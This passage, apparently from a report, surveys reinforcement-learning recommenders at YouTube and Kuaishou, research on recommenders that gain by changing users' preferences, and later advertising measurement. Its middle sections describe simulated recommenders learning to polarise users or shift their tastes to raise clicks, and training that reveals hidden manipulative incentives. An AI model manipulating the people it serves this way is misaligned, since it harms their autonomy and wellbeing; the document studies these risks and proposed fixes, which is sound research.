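The correction multiplies each example by the new model's probability of choosing the video, divided by the old system's. If the old system chose a video 10 percent of the time and the new model would choose it 50 percent of the time, that example counts five times as much as it otherwise would. YouTube had not recorded the old probabilities, so a second part of the network estimated them. Engineers capped the multiplier at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52 percent, probably because a few lucky videos then had too much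 weight.

This correction accounts only for the current choice, not for the different choices the new model would make later. A video is therefore credited with the later viewing that followed it under the old recommenders. Another adjustment stops raising a video's probability once the video is likely to make the shortlist, which leaves room for other videos.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts one after another on live users:

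| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | not given |
| Correcting for other recommenders' choices | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting for a shortlist of many videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

The researchers took the rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying YouTube more, but people who watch more videos in the same time may just be watching shorter ones. Each test also used the same reward for both groups, so the gains come from better learning and don't show what YouTube gained by looking 4 to 10 hours ahead.

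The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) called the system "a kind of long-term addiction machine". It quoted a talk in which Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, said the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years. She also said that views across the site had risen by nearly 1 percent, and that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but disputed her ranking of the launch. It said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias towards popular videos.

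The paper partly supports YouTube. With the correction, the share of shortlisted videos from outside those the old model favoured nearly tripled. "State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, and a user who tries an unfamiliar topic is in a different state even if nothing deeper has changed. But The New York Times also reported that Google's researchers had wanted to keep people watching for longer by steering them to new parts of the site, because users got bored with similar videos. Making recommendations less biased towards popular videos can also keep people watching for longer.

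### Training on the user's return

Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company, trained its recommender directly on how soon people came back. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe the main objective as minimizing the time between leaving the app and opening it again, added up over future sessions. With a discount factor of 0.95, the wait after the tenth session counts 63 percent as much as the wait after the first.

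Each time the app requests videos, Kuaishou's system sets eight weights on predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then ranks videos by the weighted sum and shows the top six. Facebook's staff had argued for years about how many points a comment should get, whereas Kuaishou's system can give comments a different weight for each person and each request.

Return time is a noisy signal, since people open even a good app less on a busy day. Kuaishou therefore divides the actual time until a user returns by the predicted time, and trains separate policies for heavy and light users so that heavy users don't dominate. It also adds immediate rewards for watch time and interactions, because return time is hard to learn from alone when it arrives hours or days later.

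Cai and colleagues compared the system with an automated search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, people in the test group opened the app 0.45 percent more often, and daily users were up 0.2 percent, equivalent to 600,000 people on an app with 300 million daily users. The share of people who returned the next day rose by 0.053 percent, and the share who returned on the seventh day by 0.063 percent. The company reports that the system has been "fully launched".

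The live test changed the learning method and the objective together, so it can't separate their effects, but a simulation built from Kuaishou's data did separate them. When a simple version of the system counted only the next return, simulated users came back after 2.00 days on average. When it also counted later returns, they came back after 1.96 days, so planning across sessions shortened the average gap by about 2 percent.

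### What is in use in 2026

YouTube's more recent ranking system, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, is the best public evidence that RL has become central to recommendations on a large platform. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos, then on the homepage and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The system trains continuously on the past few days of user histories.

The system also accounts for what happens when a user clicks nothing. Someone who leaves the watch page may return through the homepage an hour later, so leaving has some value to YouTube. If that value is 5 and watching B is worth 13.2, the click adds only 8.2. The system multiplies this difference by the chance that a user looking at the video will click it rather than leave:

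score = click / (click + leave) × added value

If 10 percent of people click a video and 10 percent leave at that point, the video gets a factor of 0.5. A video with 5 percent clicks and 1 percent departures gets 0.83, so it ranks higher if both add the same value. Switching from plain click predictions to this factor raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.66 percent, about three times the gain from the system's first launch.

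Other companies have reported live results. Zhang and colleagues describe a Tencent system that uses RL to combine predictions on a short-video platform. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports significant improvements in an A/B test on a recommender with about a billion users.

Planning ahead was still far from universal. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes it as common in the industry to predict whether a user will briefly engage with each item and then show the one with the best chance. The feed code that X published in 2026 also ranks posts by predicted immediate reactions. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies typically train their shortlisting models to predict the next item. Some newer systems, such as OneRec, use RL, but according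 to the same paper, this only makes their choices agree with an existing ranking model. A company's statement that it uses RL is therefore weak evidence that its recommender plans ahead.

Matveev and colleagues trained a music recommender on whole listening sessions. It earned 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 depending on how much of a track the person heard, with a discount factor of 0.9. YouTube's earlier correction adjusted for one choice at a time, whereas theirs adjusts for several in a row. This is more accurate in principle but noisier, because the multipliers for each choice compound, so five multipliers of 2 combine to make 32.

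They also trained a model of how listeners respond. Before recommending a track, the recommender can use this model to simulate the rest of the session and pick the track with the highest predicted total reward. The recommender had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained to predict the next track. But the researchers used a public dataset and had no live users, so part of the evidence comes from simulated listeners.

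Reported obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning (RL) include sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, demanding infrastructure and the difficulty of testing a policy before launch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) similarly describes RL methods as brittle and sensitive to their settings. Nearly everything public about live systems comes from the companies' own papers, and companies have little reason to publish failures. Ie and colleagues report a successful test of SlateQ but don't say whether YouTube adopted it. These papers also don't provide enough information to estimate what share of the recommendations people see depends on long-term training.

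### Where the later minutes come from

Counting later engagement can reduce clickbait if disappointed viewers come back less. But video B's 8 later minutes could have many causes. B may have been good, ended on a cliffhanger, introduced the viewer to a new hobby, or strengthened a habit of opening the app at bedtime. The label is 13.2 in every case. These effects come too late to affect a myopic system's score, but a system trained on LTV can score higher by producing them.

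Some researchers saw lasting effects on users as part of the purpose. Mladenov and colleagues write that a main promise of RL for recommenders is to influence the user's hidden state, for example by creating new interests. *Impatient Bandits* describes a system for podcasts, albums and playlists that predicts how strong a listening habit each recommendation will create. Its central hypothesis is that recommendations satisfy people in the long run largely by forming such habits. That is plausible for a podcast someone looks forward to every week, but the system could predict an equally strong habit for one they wish they could give up.

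Before the YouTube test, Ie and colleagues tried SlateQ on simulated users to study "how our RL methods learn to influence user interests". Each user's interest in a topic shifted a little whenever they watched a video about it. Sessions lasted longer when users watched high-quality videos, so the recommender could gain by moving their interests towards better topics. Compared with random choice, a myopic recommender got 4.5 percent more engagement, and the versions that planned ahead got between 5.8 and 9.7 percent more. The versions that planned ahead also recommended much better videos.

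Some of that gain may have come from picking better videos without changing anyone's interests, since the results don't separate the two effects. The influence was also benign because the researchers built the simulation so that higher quality kept people watching. If low-quality topics had produced the longest sessions, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for moving users' interests towards those topics instead.

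## Whether a system gains by changing its users

In SlateQ's simulated world, a recommender gained by moving people towards better videos. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that a social media system that maximises clicks can do better if, besides showing people things they like to click, it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such a system would gain by making people more extreme.

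The argument depends on three premises: some people are easier to satisfy than others, content can make people easier to satisfy, and training rewards the system for changing them in this way. If all three are true, the system has an incentive to influence its users, though it may never learn to act on that incentive.

### Testing the premises

Suppose a moderate reader clicks on 30 percent of left-wing articles and 30 percent of right-wing ones, while a partisan clicks on 60 percent of one kind and none of the other. On a front page with equal numbers of each, both readers click on 30 percent of the articles. A personalised feed can show the partisan only the kind they click on, which raises their rate to 60 percent, twice the moderate's. So a partisan can generate more clicks on a personalised feed even if they are no more interested in politics overall.

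A system scored on clicks gains from making people predictable only if they become reliable clickers. A person who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but earns the platform nothing. A system scored on the accuracy of its predictions could still gain from that person. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that such a system could also gain by driving away people who are hard to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy. A platform may have more content for them, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. All this is plausible, but it doesn't establish that political extremists click more predictably than other people. Simulations can't establish it either,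 because researchers decide how the simulated users behave.

Some evidence suggests that content can change people. Krueger and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a fake news story later found it more believable. Other studies found that seeing a lot of content from the opposing political side can make people more partisan. Neither finding shows that feeds change people in the particular ways that benefit a recommender. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

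Changing someone's tastes usually reduces clicks at first and increases engagement later, so training mostly rewards it in systems that count later engagement, as SlateQ does.

### Tracing the path from a post to a click

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to check, before building a system, whether it would have an incentive to change its users. The method uses a diagram with one node for the system's choice, one for its score and others for the relevant facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing affects another. In the paper's recommender example, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions.

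A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the system's choice, through that thing, to its score. The user's opinions after reading the posts are on such a path. The user's initial opinions affect clicks, but they aren't on such a path because no post can change what someone thought before seeing it.

The formal definition compares two expected scores under the best policy. The first, E[U], is the ordinary expected score. The second, E[U with X as under d], is the expected score when everything stays the same except X, here the user's opinions, which takes the value it would have had under a different choice, d. If the two differ for every optimal policy, the system has an incentive to control X. Suppose the best policy shows political posts and the user clicks half of them. If the same user would have clicked only 40 percent of those posts with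 the opinions they would have had after reading about gardening, then the change in opinions accounts for 10 percentage points of the click rate.

The path rule uses no numbers, so it can show that an incentive is possible but not whether it is large. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that someone must already know where the arrows go, which is easy for the parts of a system that engineers designed and harder for the parts that involve people.

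### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, hidden, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if such a system would learn the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. A myopic recommender could gain by driving away unpredictable users, but this incentive stays hidden because its training never connects its current recommendations with who uses it later.

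To find out what reveals a hidden incentive, the researchers built a simple prediction task. In each round, a program guesses two random numbers, both centred on zero, and its error is the squared distance from the truth. If the program only predicts the numbers, its best guess is zero for both. But it can also make the next round easier to predict by guessing more than 0.5 for one number, which makes the other exactly zero in that round.

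Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both then gives an average error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. Guessing 0.51 for the number that controls the next round raises the error on that number to 1.26, but removes the error on the other number a round later. A program that does this every round therefore averages a total error of 1.26 instead of 2.

Programs trained in the ordinary way passed the test. Ordinary training adjusts each guess using only the error in the current round, so it pulls a guess of 0.51 back towards zero. The researchers then kept the measure of performance the same and changed only the training method, by adding population-based training, which is commonly used to tune neural networks. This method trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. A copy that happens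 to guess above 0.5 gets easier targets and a better score, so the software duplicates it. Programs trained this way often failed the test, especially when the population was large and the software duplicated the best copies frequently.

Setting a system to ignore the future doesn't always work either. In another test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous move:

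| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward and lowers the next round's by a full point. A program that considers only the current round should therefore always defect. Yet Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates the value of each action from experience, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. The researchers had set it to give later rewards no weight and had not added population-based training. The program mostly repeated its last move, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection usually followed defection and earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection. A recommender that nearly always shows football could make a similar mistake, because most of its data on football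 would come from people it has already turned into fans.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment. A program that sacrifices something now leaves the benefit to the next program, so it no longer outscores its rivals. This reduced cheating to nearly the level of ordinary training in most versions of both tests. But with small populations and copying after every round, programs in the game still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

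The fix failed in a simulated news recommender, where showing users an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Adding population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 percent, and less when it was below. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built the simulation so that interests would always change, so the finding is how much more they changed with population-based training. The researchers also warn that similar incentives can arise in any system trained on human feedback, which would include language models trained on user ratings.

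### A recommender that learned to polarise

Krueger and colleagues used fairly simple learners, while Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that planned ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing each time among a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking each other kind. Whenever users saw articles from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

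A system could get more clicks by tampering with this user's preferences. Showing the user 30 left-wing articles brings about 12 clicks. Suppose that showing eight right-wing articles first would raise the user's click rate for left-wing ones to 70 percent. The right-wing articles would bring 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would bring 15.4, for a total of 16.2.

The recommender learned such a strategy through Q-learning. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy on users who weren't in its training data.

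The gain was small, however. A simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the polarising strategy even though a less harmful one did nearly as well. Their concern is fair, but the comparison is imperfect because the simple policy's random phase included some articles from the opposing side, which polarised people a little by accident.

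The paper's definition of tampering suggests a better comparison. Like Carroll, Chan and colleagues' test for intent, the definition depends on whether the same training would have produced any different recommendations if recommendations didn't affect preferences. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea to define agents in general, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

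By that definition, a finished ranking model is usually not an agent, because it behaves the same way whatever happens to its users. The model and its training process together can be an agent. On a platform, that process may include the product experiments used to decide which model to keep.

### Comparing a shift with a safe one

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that determined how their simulated users changed. Carroll and colleagues tried to learn such a rule from records of people's choices, so that a company could predict, before launching a new recommender, how it would change users.

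Like Dean and Morgenstern, they represent a person's preferences as a vector, or list of numbers, and each item as another. The product of the two vectors is the item's value to the person. If someone scores 0.6 for cooking and 0.2 for politics, a video purely about cooking is worth 0.6 to them and one purely about politics is worth 0.2.

A neural network estimates a person's next preferences from the history of what they saw and chose. A formula then turns those preferences into the probability of choosing each item on offer. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it recommend something, draw a choice from the model, add that choice to the history and repeat.

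The formula linking preferences to choices is a necessary assumption, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click the same three articles on campus politics. One cares about politics, and the other clicks because friends appear in the cover photos.

Carroll and colleagues then had to decide which predicted changes were bad. They chose "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust, rather than listing bad changes, and measured how far a recommender departed from them. The two safe shifts were no change from the person's original preferences and the change that would follow from random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. For each, they asked how much the person would have valued the items the recommender chose if they had those preferences.

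Suppose a feed shifts the cook's tastes to 0.2 for cooking and 0.9 for politics, while random recommendations would have left politics at 0.3. A politics video is now worth 0.9 to the cook. It would have been worth 0.2 with their original tastes and 0.3 after random recommendations, so the total is 1.4. Now suppose the feed had left the cook's tastes alone and shown a cooking video. If random recommendations would also have left the taste for cooking at 0.6, the video would have been worth 0.6 on all three counts, for a total of 1.8. The feed that changed the cook's tastes therefore scores higher on engagement alone but lower on the combined measure.

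The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. They made users' choices less random in two parts of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people there. The scores below add up the value of the chosen items over each session:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By natural shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
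| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The RL recommender got the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have found worthless. Its total score was 35 percent lower than the myopic recommender's. The myopic recommender scored 40 percent lower than the RL recommender that was penalized for departing from the safe shifts.

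Those percentages need careful interpretation. Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the same total used to rank them, so a high score was to be expected. The penalty reduced the RL recommender's engagement by 30 percent, a loss they call slight but few companies would accept without pressure. Every user was simulated. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that.

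The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A company would have to rely on the learned model instead, and its estimates were too optimistic. For one unpenalised RL recommender, the model estimated a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked that recommender far below the penalised one, so it might be good enough for comparing designs even if its estimates of the damage are wrong.

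### Removing the incentive

Instead of penalizing a system for changing people, designers can change its score so that it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, rather than for the user's real clicks, so that changing the user's opinions doesn't raise the score. But the model has to predict what the user would have clicked before the recommender influenced them. If it learns from people already influenced by earlier posts, its predictions will include that influence. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if a user saw it by itself.

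Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this to systems that make many decisions. In their example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary RL system pushes the person to earn the 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues instead score every plan as if the person stayed where they were, so pushing gains nothing and the robot takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, because it still responds to changes it didn't cause.

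The same method would remove the gain from polarising the left-wing user. The system would score each later left-wing article at the original click rate of 40 percent. Eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones would then count as 9.6 clicks instead of 16.2, fewer than the 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in the simulated news recommender where context swapping had failed. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. They also found a likely reason why context swapping had failed. It slowed learning at first, which limited the drift, but later made the recommender more accurate. In this simulation, a more accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which changes their preferences faster.

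The new method slowed the drift but did not stop it. Users changed somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its ordinary behaviour is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a person for whom the most interesting content is also radicalising. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show that person the content.

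Myopic systems can also change their users, which is a serious problem for the idea that such systems are safe. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender moved users in the same direction as the RL one, though less strongly. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, repeating anything a person slightly likes eventually makes them love it, so a system that plans ahead gains almost nothing over a myopic one. A recommender could try to keep people's tastes steady, but it would first have to learn those tastes, and every recommendation it made to learn them would change them.

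The method is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't measure, over more than one step, the effects the method depends on, so a company would need a trustworthy model of how its users change. The company could avoid needing one by assuming that tastes stay fixed, but Kasirzadeh and Evans object that people also change for their own reasons. Someone who takes up politics after an election would still get very little of it from a recommender with an old model of their interests.

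### Whether real effects are strong enough to learn

In these simulations, people change a lot within tens or hundreds of steps. Mladenov and colleagues estimate that real influence builds up far more slowly, so an incentive to change users may exist on a real platform but be too weak for any model to detect.

Suppose one recommendation adds 0.01 minutes to a person's viewing the following week, and weekly viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. An experiment would need about 288 million people in each group for the effect to reach twice its standard error. If a whole policy, used for months, adds one minute a week, the experiment would need only about 29,000 people in each group. A learning system can reduce this difference in sample size by pooling evidence from similar recommendations, but the difference is still large.

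This objection is therefore strongest against the idea that a ranking model learns by itself how to change people. It is weaker against A/B tests of whole policies, which can detect small average changes in people, as Google's ad experiments did. If a system does gain by influencing tastes, such tests may well select for that influence long before any model learns to plan for it, much as population-based training did in the prediction task.

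### Which changes people would endorse

None of the baselines is neutral. Using a person's original preferences as the baseline treats all growth as damage. Random recommendations depend on the catalogue, so on a site where most videos are about gaming, the "natural" shift would include a lot of gaming. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to ask how people would change if they could see everything and choose freely, but nobody can collect that data. They used random recommendations as an approximation and acknowledge that their measure will sometimes flag harmless changes.

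Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, think a better baseline wouldn't be enough. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes they didn't. If a recipe site gradually taught this person to enjoy mushrooms, the person would be grateful, but Carroll and colleagues' measure could count the change as a departure from the safe shifts, and a model of the person's old tastes would never suggest mushrooms. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a recommender has to know people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They write that "causal analysis alone won't cut it" and criticise the proposals of Everitt, Carroll and Farquhar for leaving meta-preferences out.

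People can also care about how they change. Someone might be happy to grow fond of opera by going to performances, but resent a company for steering them towards it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a person and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred. A user who had watched a few 1970s musicals could then say whether they reflected a real interest or were an anomaly.

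The earlier papers anticipated part of this criticism. Krueger and colleagues write that removing an incentive to change people is different from giving a system an incentive to keep them the same, and they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues also say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed. Farquhar and colleagues avoid saying which preferences are desirable because they think designers shouldn't have to, and perhaps shouldn't be allowed to.

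Ashton and Franklin seem right that the difference between help and manipulation depends partly on what the person wants to become. But Farquhar and colleagues have a good reason for leaving this out of the recommender's score. If a recommender scores higher when people approve of how they have changed, it could gain by changing what they approve of. Ashton and Franklin admit a recommender might do this, and say nobody knows how easy it would be. Before people start using the feed, a platform could ask them which changes they would welcome, and then keep to those answers. The answers would eventually go out of date, though more slowly than a record of tastes if meta-preferences are as stable as Ashton and Franklin believe.

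## How advertising moved from finding likely buyers to causing purchases

Advertisers pay to change what people do, so a company that sells ads has a reason to influence its users. But for much of the history of online advertising, what advertisers bought was only loosely related to whether ads changed people's behavior.

At first, advertisers paid to have their ads shown. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, give typical prices of $1 to $5 per thousand showings for display ads, which a site earns even if nobody notices the ad. Search engines then charged by the click, so they multiplied each bid by a predicted click rate. But a click alone earns a shop nothing, and platforms later let advertisers choose the action they wanted, such as a purchase or a sign-up, which advertisers call a conversion.

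With automated bidding, the advertiser sets the value of a conversion, such as a purchase, and the software calculates a bid for each showing of the ad. If a purchase is worth $30 and the model estimates that a person has a 0.1 percent chance of buying, showing that person the ad is worth 3 cents. At a 0.5 percent chance, it is worth 15 cents. The advertiser can still set limits such as age or place, but the software selects whom to target within them.

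### How purchases got back to the platform

People usually buy on the shop's own website, where Facebook can't see the purchase. The tracking pixel solved this problem with a few lines of code that the shop adds to a page such as its order confirmation. When a customer loads that page, the pixel sends a record of the purchase to Facebook, which can match it to an account even if the person saw the ad on a phone and bought on a laptop.

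*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which Meta shows an ad to some people, records who buys, trains a model to predict who is likely to buy, shows the ad to new people and retrains. The researchers also measured the value of the purchase data in an experiment with more than 100,000 advertisers. For a small share of each advertiser's traffic, Meta aimed the ads at people likely to click instead of people likely to buy. Under each approach, it also withheld the ads from random groups of users, so the researchers could count the customers the ads had added.

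With purchase data, the median cost of an extra customer was $43.88. Without the data, it would rise 37 percent, to $60.19. Ads aimed at likely buyers also produced more customers per dollar six months later. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which stood to lose from limits on tracking, but a comparison between randomly assigned groups is hard to bias. Investors had already reached a similar view. After Apple made it easier for iPhone users to refuse tracking, the big advertising platforms quickly lost more than $140 billion in market value.

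### Predicting a buyer and persuading one

A model trained on purchases learns who buys, whereas an advertiser needs to know who buys because of the ad. Suppose person X has a 20 percent chance of buying some running shoes without seeing the ad and a 21 percent chance after seeing it. Person Y's chance rises from 2 percent to 6 percent. A response model, which predicts who will buy after seeing the ad, prefers X. An uplift model predicts the difference that the ad makes:

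uplift(x) = P(purchase | ad, x) − P(purchase | no ad, x)

Here x is what the system knows about the person. The uplift is 1 percentage point for X and 4 points for Y, so an uplift model prefers Y. If it costs 50 cents to reach each person, the two groups compare as follows:

| | 1,000 people like X | 1,000 people like Y |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with the ad | 210 | 60 |
| Purchases without the ad | 200 | 20 |
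| Purchases caused by the ad | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per purchase | $2.38 | $8.33 |
| Cost per purchase caused | $50.00 | $12.50 |

An advertiser that looks at the cost per purchase will put its money into X, where the ad achieves almost nothing.

Uplift is harder to learn than response because each person either sees the ad or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes. A common solution is to withhold the ad from some people at random, fit one model to those who could see it and another to those who couldn't, and subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a casino that had been choosing which customers to offer promotions based on how they gambled. Researchers used its records to estimate how much each kind of customer responded to a promotion. In a field experiment, targeting based on those estimates increased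 profit more than the alternatives did.

Finding likely buyers and causing purchases are overlapping goals, since someone who never buys shoes is a poor prospect for either. In the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues, Meta's software added more customers per dollar than software that targeted likely clickers, even though it targeted likely buyers rather than people whom the ads would cause to buy.

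### Paying for customers who were already coming

For years the common way to judge an online ad was last-click attribution, which credits each purchase to the last ad the customer clicked. Under that rule, a platform gets as much credit for a purchase the customer would have made anyway as for one the ad caused. It is also easier to find people who are about to buy than to persuade others to, so the rule rewards platforms for showing ads to likely buyers.

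eBay found out how much this could cost. It had been paying search engines to show its ads to people who typed "eBay" into the search box. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis report in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015) what happened when eBay stopped buying such ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines. Free search results replaced 99.5 percent of the lost clicks. People who had been clicking the ad simply clicked the ordinary link to eBay.

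That might have been true only of searches for the company's name, so eBay also withdrew its other Google search ads, for words such as "shoes", from about 30 percent of America's 210 media markets. The researchers estimated a return of −63 percent, meaning eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent. The ads did persuade new and infrequent customers to buy more, but most of the money went on clicks by regular customers, whose purchases the ads didn't change.

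A little-known shop might gain much more from such ads, since it has few regular customers and no free link near the top of the page. But the result weakens the common assumption that platforms had a strong incentive to cause purchases, because a platform had less need to do so if it could earn well from ads shown to people who were already about to buy.

### Why advertisers rarely know what they got

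An advertiser that distrusts clicks can run an experiment, but the experiment may need millions of people. Lewis and Rao studied 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which spent $2.8 million on the ads. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

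Suppose the retailer keeps half of each sale as profit and wants a 25 percent return. It then needs 17.5 cents of profit per person, so the ads must raise sales by 35 cents. The strength of the evidence from an experiment is:

t = √(N / 2) × (0.35 / 75)

N is the number of people in each group, and t is the effect divided by its standard error. A t above about 1.65 would rule out a useless campaign by the paper's standard. With a million people in each group, t is 3.3 on average. With 100,000, it is only 1.04, and the experiment would fail to detect this quite profitable campaign 74 percent of the time. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a retailer could run a large, careful experiment and still not know whether the campaign had made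 or lost money.

Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is a much less reliable way to measure the ad's effect than a randomized experiment. If an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale brings $30 in profit, the ad breaks even by persuading one person in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that gap is 60 times the effect the advertiser is trying to measure. Lewis and Rao give a figure of 600 times, which requires a gap of ten percentage points.

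Such comparisons can even show an effect in the wrong direction. Dorai-Raj and Zigmond, two Google employees, report that YouTube viewers who saw more ads also seemed to watch more videos, because longer visits have room for more ads. When YouTube withheld ads at random, it found that channels showing video ads on at least 1 percent of their views were losing 5 percent of those views.

Facebook's lift tests offer a cleaner comparison by randomly putting part of an advertiser's audience in a control group that never sees the campaign. Whenever the campaign's ad wins the auction for someone in that group, Facebook shows the runner-up ad instead, so the control group sees what it would have seen without the campaign.

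*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) used 15 of these tests to check whether analysts could get the same answers without a control group. In half of the studies, statistical estimates of how much the ads raised purchases were off by a factor of three. The estimates usually overstated the effect, because people who use Facebook heavily see more ads and also shop more online, and because the ad system targets likely buyers.

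Better data and methods might have fixed this, so Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough*, tried again with 663 tests and over 5,000 facts about each user. For the outcomes closest to a sale, such as purchases and registrations, the tests showed a median increase of 5 percent among people who saw the ads. The estimates were 24 percent with a modern machine-learning method and 64 percent with the more traditional method of matching similar users. The researchers blame missing data more than bad models. Facebook chooses who sees an ad through billions of auctions, and doesn't usually keep the details that an analyst would need to account for that choice.

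These were large advertisers that had chosen to experiment, so the 5 percent may not apply to others. It is still good evidence that Facebook ads cause some purchases, and that ordinary campaign reports can make the ads look several times more persuasive than they are.

Measurement also affects what a platform gains by influencing people. If advertisers judge a platform by last clicks, it can prosper by finding likely buyers. If they judge it by lift tests, it has to find people who will buy only if they see the ad, or find a message that works on likely buyers. In an older survey, *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley welcomed a shift from asking "who to hit" to "what do I get". This shift is good for advertisers, but more accurate measurement also gives platforms a stronger incentive to change what people do.

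### Whether ads work better when they match personality

Many people first heard of psychological targeting in 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data to profile voters. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported the best-known field test, three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people.

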